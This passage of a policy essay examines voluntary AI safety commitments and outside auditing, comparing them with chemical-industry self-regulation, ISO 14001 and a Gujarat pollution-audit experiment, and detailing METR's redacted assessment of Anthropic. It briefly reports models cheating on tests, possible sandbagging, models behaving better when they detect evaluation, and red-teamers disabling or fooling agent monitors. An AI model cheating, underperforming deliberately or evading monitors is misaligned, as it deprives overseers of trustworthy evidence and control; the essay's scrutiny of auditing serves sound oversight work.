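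| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Did not sign | Not on the list | Did not sign |

The American companies that stay out differ from one scheme to another, which would not happen if safety alone decided who joined. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord but signed the whole Code, while Meta's chief executive drafted the Accord and his company rejected the Code. Microsoft also takes part in the US government's pre-release testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A company's view of a particular text, or of the government behind it, seems to explain at least as much as its safety does. This is close to Dye's case. Customers have little reason to assume the worst when they see that Microsoft is missing from the Accord, so a company with something to hide could also stay out without customers assuming the worst.

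The absence of Chinese developers from the Accord also means little, because it was an agreement between American companies and their president. Their absence from the Code is more informative, since the AI Act covers models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai, did sign the Seoul summit commitments, which eventually had twenty signatories. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three had published the safety framework it promised.

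Alibaba and DeepSeek also release many of their models with open weights, which means anyone can download a model's numerical parameters and run a copy. This weakens the pressure on them to be audited, because a developer that gives a model away has fewer paying customers to lose. An outside auditor can also do some of the work without the company's consent by downloading and examining the model, but still can't see training records, internal safety decisions or unreleased models. And because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, a favourable audit of the original doesn't show that the altered copies are safe. Open release doesn't rule out taking part, though, as France's Mistral AI publishes weights for many of its models and signed the Code.

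### How well companies have kept earlier promises

Signing a voluntary commitment demands little of a company if nobody checks whether it follows through. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the Biden-era commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. They divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to look for faults, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

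The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Results on single commitments varied even more. The average score for the commitment to protect model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their adversarial testing covered all the risks named in the commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many companies received credit automatically because they made no models that produce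 either.

These figures measure only what companies have published about their conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Silence is harder to justify for other commitments, such as rewarding outsiders who report faults, on which eight of the sixteen companies also scored zero. Outsiders need to know about a reward scheme to respond to it, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't have one.

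The scoring was sometimes generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also found several commitments too vague to judge with confidence, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the three highest scores and are the only companies in the table that signed all three agreements. This roughly fits partial unravelling, in which the best companies come forward and the rest hold back. The evidence is thin, because disclosure raises a company's score, and because Nvidia signed the Accord with a score of 50% while Microsoft, with 73%, did not.

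The record on the Seoul commitments is similar. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, so eight had missed a promise that anyone could check on their websites. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria modelled on established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, which they think may be natural in such a young field, but they also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. An auditor comparing a company's conduct with its framework would face the same problem.

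None of this research can show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have scored 83% without signing. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that signed with similar ones that did not, over several years and with reliable data on both. Nobody has done this for AI, but researchers have done it for the American chemical industry.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

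In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It badly damaged the reputation of other chemical companies too, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

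*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Every member of the industry association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than a hundred management practices, but the codes set no performance targets. For instance, a company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose its own target, and a programme to save office paper might have counted. Each year it assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

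The study could test the programme because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a trade body. It used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and industry.

Large companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that depended heavily on chemicals or had well-known names. Name recognition was measured by asking business students whether they recognised each name. These are the firms with the most to lose from a bad collective reputation. But firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join, which is the opposite of what unravelling predicts.

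The reason is probably that members weren't inspected, so membership proved nothing. In the example with five companies, an audit reveals the true score, so only good companies gain from one. Membership without inspection is worth most to a company with something to hide, and King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". A member accused of negligence could say it followed accepted industry practice, and as long as outsiders couldn't check, it had the benefits of looking responsible without the expense.

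Members did not improve faster than non-members after joining. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, though the gap was only about a tenth of a standard deviation a year, and controlling for fixed differences between firms made it statistically insignificant. The evidence that the programme did no good is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about eleven percentage points among non-members and only about two among members. One explanation suggested in the study is that campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, companies that stayed out faced pressure that members avoided.

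The data have weaknesses. The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, add that the fixed-effects result depends on the few plants that changed status, and that the yearly output figures were unreliable.

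Their own test followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year among members and by only 2.6% among non-members, but the two groups differed in other ways that might explain this. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins, they used the fact that firms join as a whole while pollution varies from plant to plant. If local pressure on a factory in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's factory in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. When they compared members' plants with equivalent plants outside the programme in this way, they found that membership did not reduce pollution. In several versions of the test, toxic air pollution from members' plants was 7–9% higher, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

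Two teams using different methods found no benefit from a voluntary programme that had a detailed code and signatures from chief executives but no outside check. The AI commitments of 2023 had much the same design. Both initiatives also responded to a threat to an industry's reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade body can protect a reputation by influencing public perception without fixing the underlying problem.

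### Whether outside certification helps

Defenders of voluntary schemes can fairly reply that this evidence is about self-assessment, whereas the Accord calls for an outside auditor. The chemical industry made a similar reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, called the industry's progress to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable", but gave no figures to show that it had reduced pollution. Both sets of pollution data end before outside certification began in 2002, so they can't show whether the reform worked.

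A better test is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that dates from 1996. To be certified, a company must set its own environmental targets, give staff responsibility for meeting them and review its progress. It normally hires an outside certifier to confirm that it has done so. The standard sets no limit on pollution. In that respect it resembles the Accord, under which an auditor checks controls that the company designed.

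Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found better results than those for Responsible Care. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied several thousand American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for which facilities chose to be certified. They called the standard a "weak sword" because it requires audits but doesn't make companies publish the findings. Michael Toffel (2006) compared certified plants with similar uncertified ones and found that the standard attracted plants that were already cleaner than average, and that these plants improved further after adopting it.

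Toffel's more important finding for voluntary auditing is that a scheme with an outside inspector attracted cleaner plants. Responsible Care had attracted dirtier firms, and the disclosure argument predicts this difference when false claims become harder to make. It is less certain that plants improve after joining. Philippe Barla (2007) followed pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found that certification did not reduce suspended solids or the volume of waste water, and only modestly reduced another measure of water pollution. The effect probably depends largely on how seriously a company takes the system once it has the certificate.

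So the reply is partly right. An outside check seems to make membership in a voluntary scheme a more reliable sign of good performance, and may lead to some improvement among members. It has much less effect on companies that never apply. If cleaner plants get the certificate and dirtier ones do without, the scheme helps buyers choose between them, but the worst pollution continues unless buyers care enough to go elsewhere. The American plants in these studies also had to obey legal pollution limits, whether or not they had a certificate.

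King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with a more successful scheme in nuclear power, where operators inspect one another through an industry institute. The nuclear scheme had fewer companies, regulation reduced the competition between them, and a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and can find out what each firm is doing.

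Being informed is the harder condition to meet in AI. A separate law made every large plant report its emissions, including plants whose owners had not joined Responsible Care. Without those reports, researchers could not have shown that the programme had failed. King and Lenox warned that in many industries such an investigation "would be almost impossible". AI developers publish no comparable yearly figures on dangerous behaviour, thefts of model weights or failed safeguards. In five years, outsiders may have no way of finding out whether the six signatories of the Accord are any safer than Microsoft and Amazon.

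## What auditors are allowed to see and to publish

Outsiders can learn how safely a developer works only from what it publishes or from someone it has let in. An auditor with access may learn a great deal but be able to share little of it. The fullest example so far comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. On 5 November 2026 it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR reached a clear conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

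### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at about two and a half full-time people, which amounts to a little over half a year of work for one person. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

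*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access unprecedented. Anthropic supplied measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for good results. It also shared figures on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

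One of the most useful things METR learned was when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Outsiders can date a model only by its public release, so their record omits any model the company never releases. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could explain the recent gains as a single jump, but the newer internal models made that hard to believe and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

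METR's access also had limits. It worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it had to trust the scores Anthropic had recorded for them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

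Anthropic may have had a harmless reason for dropping the check. But any developer can say it takes safety seriously, and the share of computing power it devotes to safety is one of the few ways to test that claim with numbers. METR at least told readers that the plan had changed. If a contract had kept the scope confidential, readers would not have known that anyone had proposed the check.

### An estimate of about two

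Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said that a true multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

Much of the public evidence comes from one index. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR's main analysis found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

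The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the analyst's choices. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, which is below the bottom of the interval. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Someone with only these public numbers could reasonably argue for either a modest or a dramatic acceleration.

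The causes of the acceleration were also uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff disagreed among themselves about how much AI had contributed.

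METR also treated the company's informal Slack polls as very loose evidence. In them, employees said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and it may fail anyway. A company could easily have advertised the twelvefold figure, while an auditor who has talked to the staff can explain why it means much less than it seems to.

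METR could not determine how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, where results are harder to judge. Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming saturated, with models scoring so close to the maximum that further progress was hard to measure. Anthropic may have gone through an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

### What Anthropic removed

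METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that METR chose its methods and wrote its own conclusions, while Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. Following an approach to transparency that it had published on 14 October, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

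METR used both rights. It told readers that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the main items withheld were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

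Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, but the material on bottlenecks is missing, so an outside expert cannot tell which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them. The public figures run from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR settled on its main estimate of about two partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot read. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

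Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained six weeks earlier why this kind of reliance is a problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that readers should not also have to trust evaluators to be right about a difficult scientific question. One of Cotra's reasons is that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. After heavy redaction, a careless auditor's report could look much like a careful one's. METR has a record that readers can consult, but some of the auditors companies hire under the Accord may have no such record in AI.

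According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers speed up their work. This reason is partly commercial and partly about safety. If faster AI development is dangerous, it makes sense not to publish instructions for it. But a company that cared only about staying ahead would remove the same passages, so readers can't infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions. The reason for redacting also becomes stronger as the findings become more serious, because the best evidence that a technique speeds up research is also the evidence a rival would most want.

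Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not let the committee see the full report or the material left out of it. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for outsiders to check, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

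A parliamentary committee is not a rival developer, so the stated reason applies to it only if the committee might leak the material. A second evaluator could also check METR's work without publishing the material, by reading the full text under the same confidentiality terms and reporting whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic would have to agree to that too.

### The August Risk Report in public and in private

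A second document, which METR published on the same day, is closer to an audit in the ordinary sense because it compares the claims in Anthropic's latest Risk Report with the evidence. The Risk Report is a periodic account of the dangers Anthropic's models pose. Anthropic published the latest one on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

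In the public version, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

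METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators suggested a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

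The public statement was therefore accurate if 1.97 was the right number. An auditor hired only to check whether the company's statements were true could have passed it, even though it made the company seem further from the line than it was. METR could identify the problem because it could compare the statement with the private text. Anthropic deserves some credit, because it had the right to redact any non-public information in the review and evidently let METR describe the private version.

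The correction affected how close Anthropic was to an early warning threshold, but not its overall conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, though METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's November estimate of "about twice" does not prove that the August statement was false, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's statement compared research with AI assistance to research without it. METR's main estimate compared how fast models improved in 2026 with how fast they improved in an earlier period. If that rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. One figure also describes July and the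 other October.

METR had also criticized the previous Risk Report. In a review dated May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

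METR then wrote a second version of that review reflecting the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but advised people to read the first version. The February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The November table of missing evidence was an improvement on this.

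Anthropic agreed to two voluntary reviews, and both improved what it had told the public about its own risks. But the second correction came twelve weeks after the Risk Report and sixteen weeks after the date the report described. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they improved more in those sixteen weeks than they would have in seven months at the old rate.

### Access at other developers

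Evaluators had seen much less a year earlier. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to reveal whether the test results might be misleading. The checklist was useful, but it consisted of the company's own answers. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of the model cheating.

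In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore see what the public version would leave out.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further by taking part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of the terms. METR tested the companies' internal models, with access to the models' reasoning, and wrote a private report for each company. METR then needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR states that the companies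 held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Anthropic and OpenAI also let outsiders attack the systems that monitor their own AI agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems and, acting as a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found weaknesses.

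| When | Developer | What METR could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 and its reasoning, and answers to a checklist |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Redacted and unredacted drafts of a sabotage report |
| February–March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Internal models and their reasoning, and non-public evidence about control of agents |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | Monitoring of internal agents, from inside the company |
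| Around July 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents, in a three-week exercise |
| August–October 2026 | Anthropic | Research data, forecasts and staff, over eleven weeks |

The table covers only one evaluator, so a developer missing from it may have let another body test its models. METR also lists Amazon, which did not sign the Accord, as a past partner. xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not on METR's list.

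Anthropic has given METR the most extensive access of any developer in the table, and METR has criticised it in the most detail as a result. Anthropic's rivals may be accelerating just as fast or describing their risks less accurately, and an assessment of one company cannot reveal that. A reader who compared only the number of published criticisms would think worse of Anthropic than of its rivals. This gives other developers a reason to offer less access.

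The contract terms are also a poor guide to how much a company will withhold. In October 2026 METR staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, on the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Two weeks later, the company removed most of the key evidence from a report that METR published on better terms.

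The likely explanation is the subject matter. The October review used only the internal Risk Report, so it contained fewer secrets. The acceleration assessment drew on Anthropic's research methods, which its competitors would most like to copy. Earlier that year, METR had investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Cotra thought a careful reader of the resulting report could interpret the evidence about as well as its authors could. Voluntary audits may therefore be quite open about incidents and safeguards but much less open about how fast a company is progressing.

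Before the acceleration assessment appeared, Anthropic said it wanted outsiders to have deep access routinely. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. It says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they examine.

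Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what it understands about its systems and what its evaluators understand. This is worth doing because an evaluator who knows as much as the staff is hard to mislead, but it does not close the gap between the evaluators and everyone else. METR's access in the acceleration assessment went beyond what AAL-1 of the AI Assurance Levels requires, but the work did not cover the whole company, as AAL-2 would.

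### Limits that a law would not remove

Some of the restrictions on METR existed only because Anthropic took part voluntarily. Anthropic could decline requests for data, drop the check on computing power, and decide alone what to redact. METR noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A law could guarantee the auditor's access, including to the computing records, and let a regulator or court settle disputes over redactions.

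A law requiring AI audits would probably still leave much of the evidence secret. Large companies are legally required to have their accounts audited, and their auditors publish an opinion on the accounts without publishing the ledgers. An AI auditor with the same powers would still have to keep training methods confidential. The main benefit would be that a public authority could read the full report, even if the public could not.

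Every auditor that holds such secrets also becomes a target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A developer reluctant to share its research data can cite these incidents, and giving the auditor a legal right to the data would not make the auditor's computers safer.

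Auditing is also difficult because AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR has considered building simulations realistic enough to pass for ordinary use, though it is unsure whether this can work. It was also exploring probes that read a model's internal activity for signs that it may have detected a test, and said that it might later study how companies could track bad behaviour in real use. Both the probes and the tracking need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it, and neither would guarantee that a model behaves the same way after the test.

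Making audits compulsory would not resolve the scientific uncertainty either. Cotra argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should put more effort into producing evidence than into checking those claims. The acceleration assessment did produce evidence, but METR cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic read that material in full and remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

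## Whether an auditor chosen and paid by the company stays independent

When much of the evidence is secret, readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement. The audited company usually chose that auditor and often pays the fee, so the auditor may be worse off for reporting bad news. Accounting, credit rating and pollution control have had this problem for decades. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how badly this conflict of interest distorted factory audits and tested a remedy.

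### How lenient auditors win work

Competition for clients can make auditors lenient even if no company offers a bribe. A company that needs an audit can choose among several auditors, each of which wants to be hired and then hired again. Companies tend to prefer auditors that cause them less trouble, so a reputation for leniency brings in work, and a strict auditor loses clients unless it becomes more lenient. Readers could prevent this by ignoring lenient auditors' reports, but a clean report looks the same whether the auditor was lenient or strict. A lenient auditor can also charge less, because if it already knows what it will write, it can skip much of the checking.

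The risk of exposure pushes the other way. An auditor gains from softening a report when

*qV* > *pL*

where *V* is the value of future work with the company, *q* is how much a softer report improves the auditor's chance of getting that work, *p* is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. In voluntary AI audits *p* is probably low, because few outsiders can see the evidence.

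Credit ratings offer some evidence that *V* matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Auditors may also be lenient without noticing. Max Bazerman and colleagues, whose work the paper also cites, suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

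### Why refusing the fee is not enough

An auditor that takes no money from the company, as METR took none from Anthropic, still needs the company to grant it access. Access then takes the place of the fee as *V*. Lost access may be even harder to replace than a lost fee, because an accounting firm that loses one client can look for another among thousands of companies, while an AI auditor has only about five frontier developers to study.

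Groups whose work mostly doesn't rely on access can criticise developers more freely, because losing access would do them less harm. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Auditors have less of this freedom because audits rely on access.

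Working inside the company creates another kind of dependence. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about thirty AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that embedded auditors get a desk, go to Friday drinks and find that "the staffers become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

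Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. If he is right on both points, the contact auditors need for an informative audit will also make it harder for them to deliver a harsh verdict. Replacing the auditor every few years would help, but each new team would have to spend weeks learning how the company works. The United States considered compulsory rotation for company auditors after the Enron scandal. Three former heads of the financial regulator supported it, but it did not become law.

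### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a certified audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

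Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new audit system in a sample of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system, which applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

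1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

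Towards the end, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' emissions in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeated readings showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes and attracts little attention. Only 19% of the repeated readings fell in that band.

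Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the plant had not chosen the firm, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the difference.

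Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because they put less pollution into water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as having a factory's electricity cut off, mostly for plants far above the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

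The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, a central pool without random assignment would still let a factory seek out a lenient auditor.

The new system did not stop some factories from avoiding audits altogether. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, although the penalty could be closure. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but the pollution data suggest that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that stayed out. If this many plants file no report when the law requires audits, a voluntary scheme will probably leave an even larger share unaudited.

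### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI is that firms working under both systems reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them, even though their managers and professional rules stayed the same. A developer therefore can't settle doubts about independence just by hiring an auditor with a good reputation.

Reputation may still protect AI audits better than it protected those in Gujarat, where dozens of small firms competed on price. A well-known evaluator has more to lose from a scandal, which raises *L*. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have a stronger reason to be accurate when there are few of them in a market. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight from a regulator.

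The diagnosis applies to AI auditing more readily than the remedy does. Random assignment worked because a factory could not dismiss its auditor, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can leave. The repeated readings worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney against a numerical limit, 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre. There is no such number for judging whether a company's safety controls are adequate. The European think tank interface points out that people who test general-purpose models have great discretion over their methods, which gives them ways to bias the outcome. Two honest AI auditors could also disagree for good reasons, and a bonus for agreement might only encourage them to copy each other.

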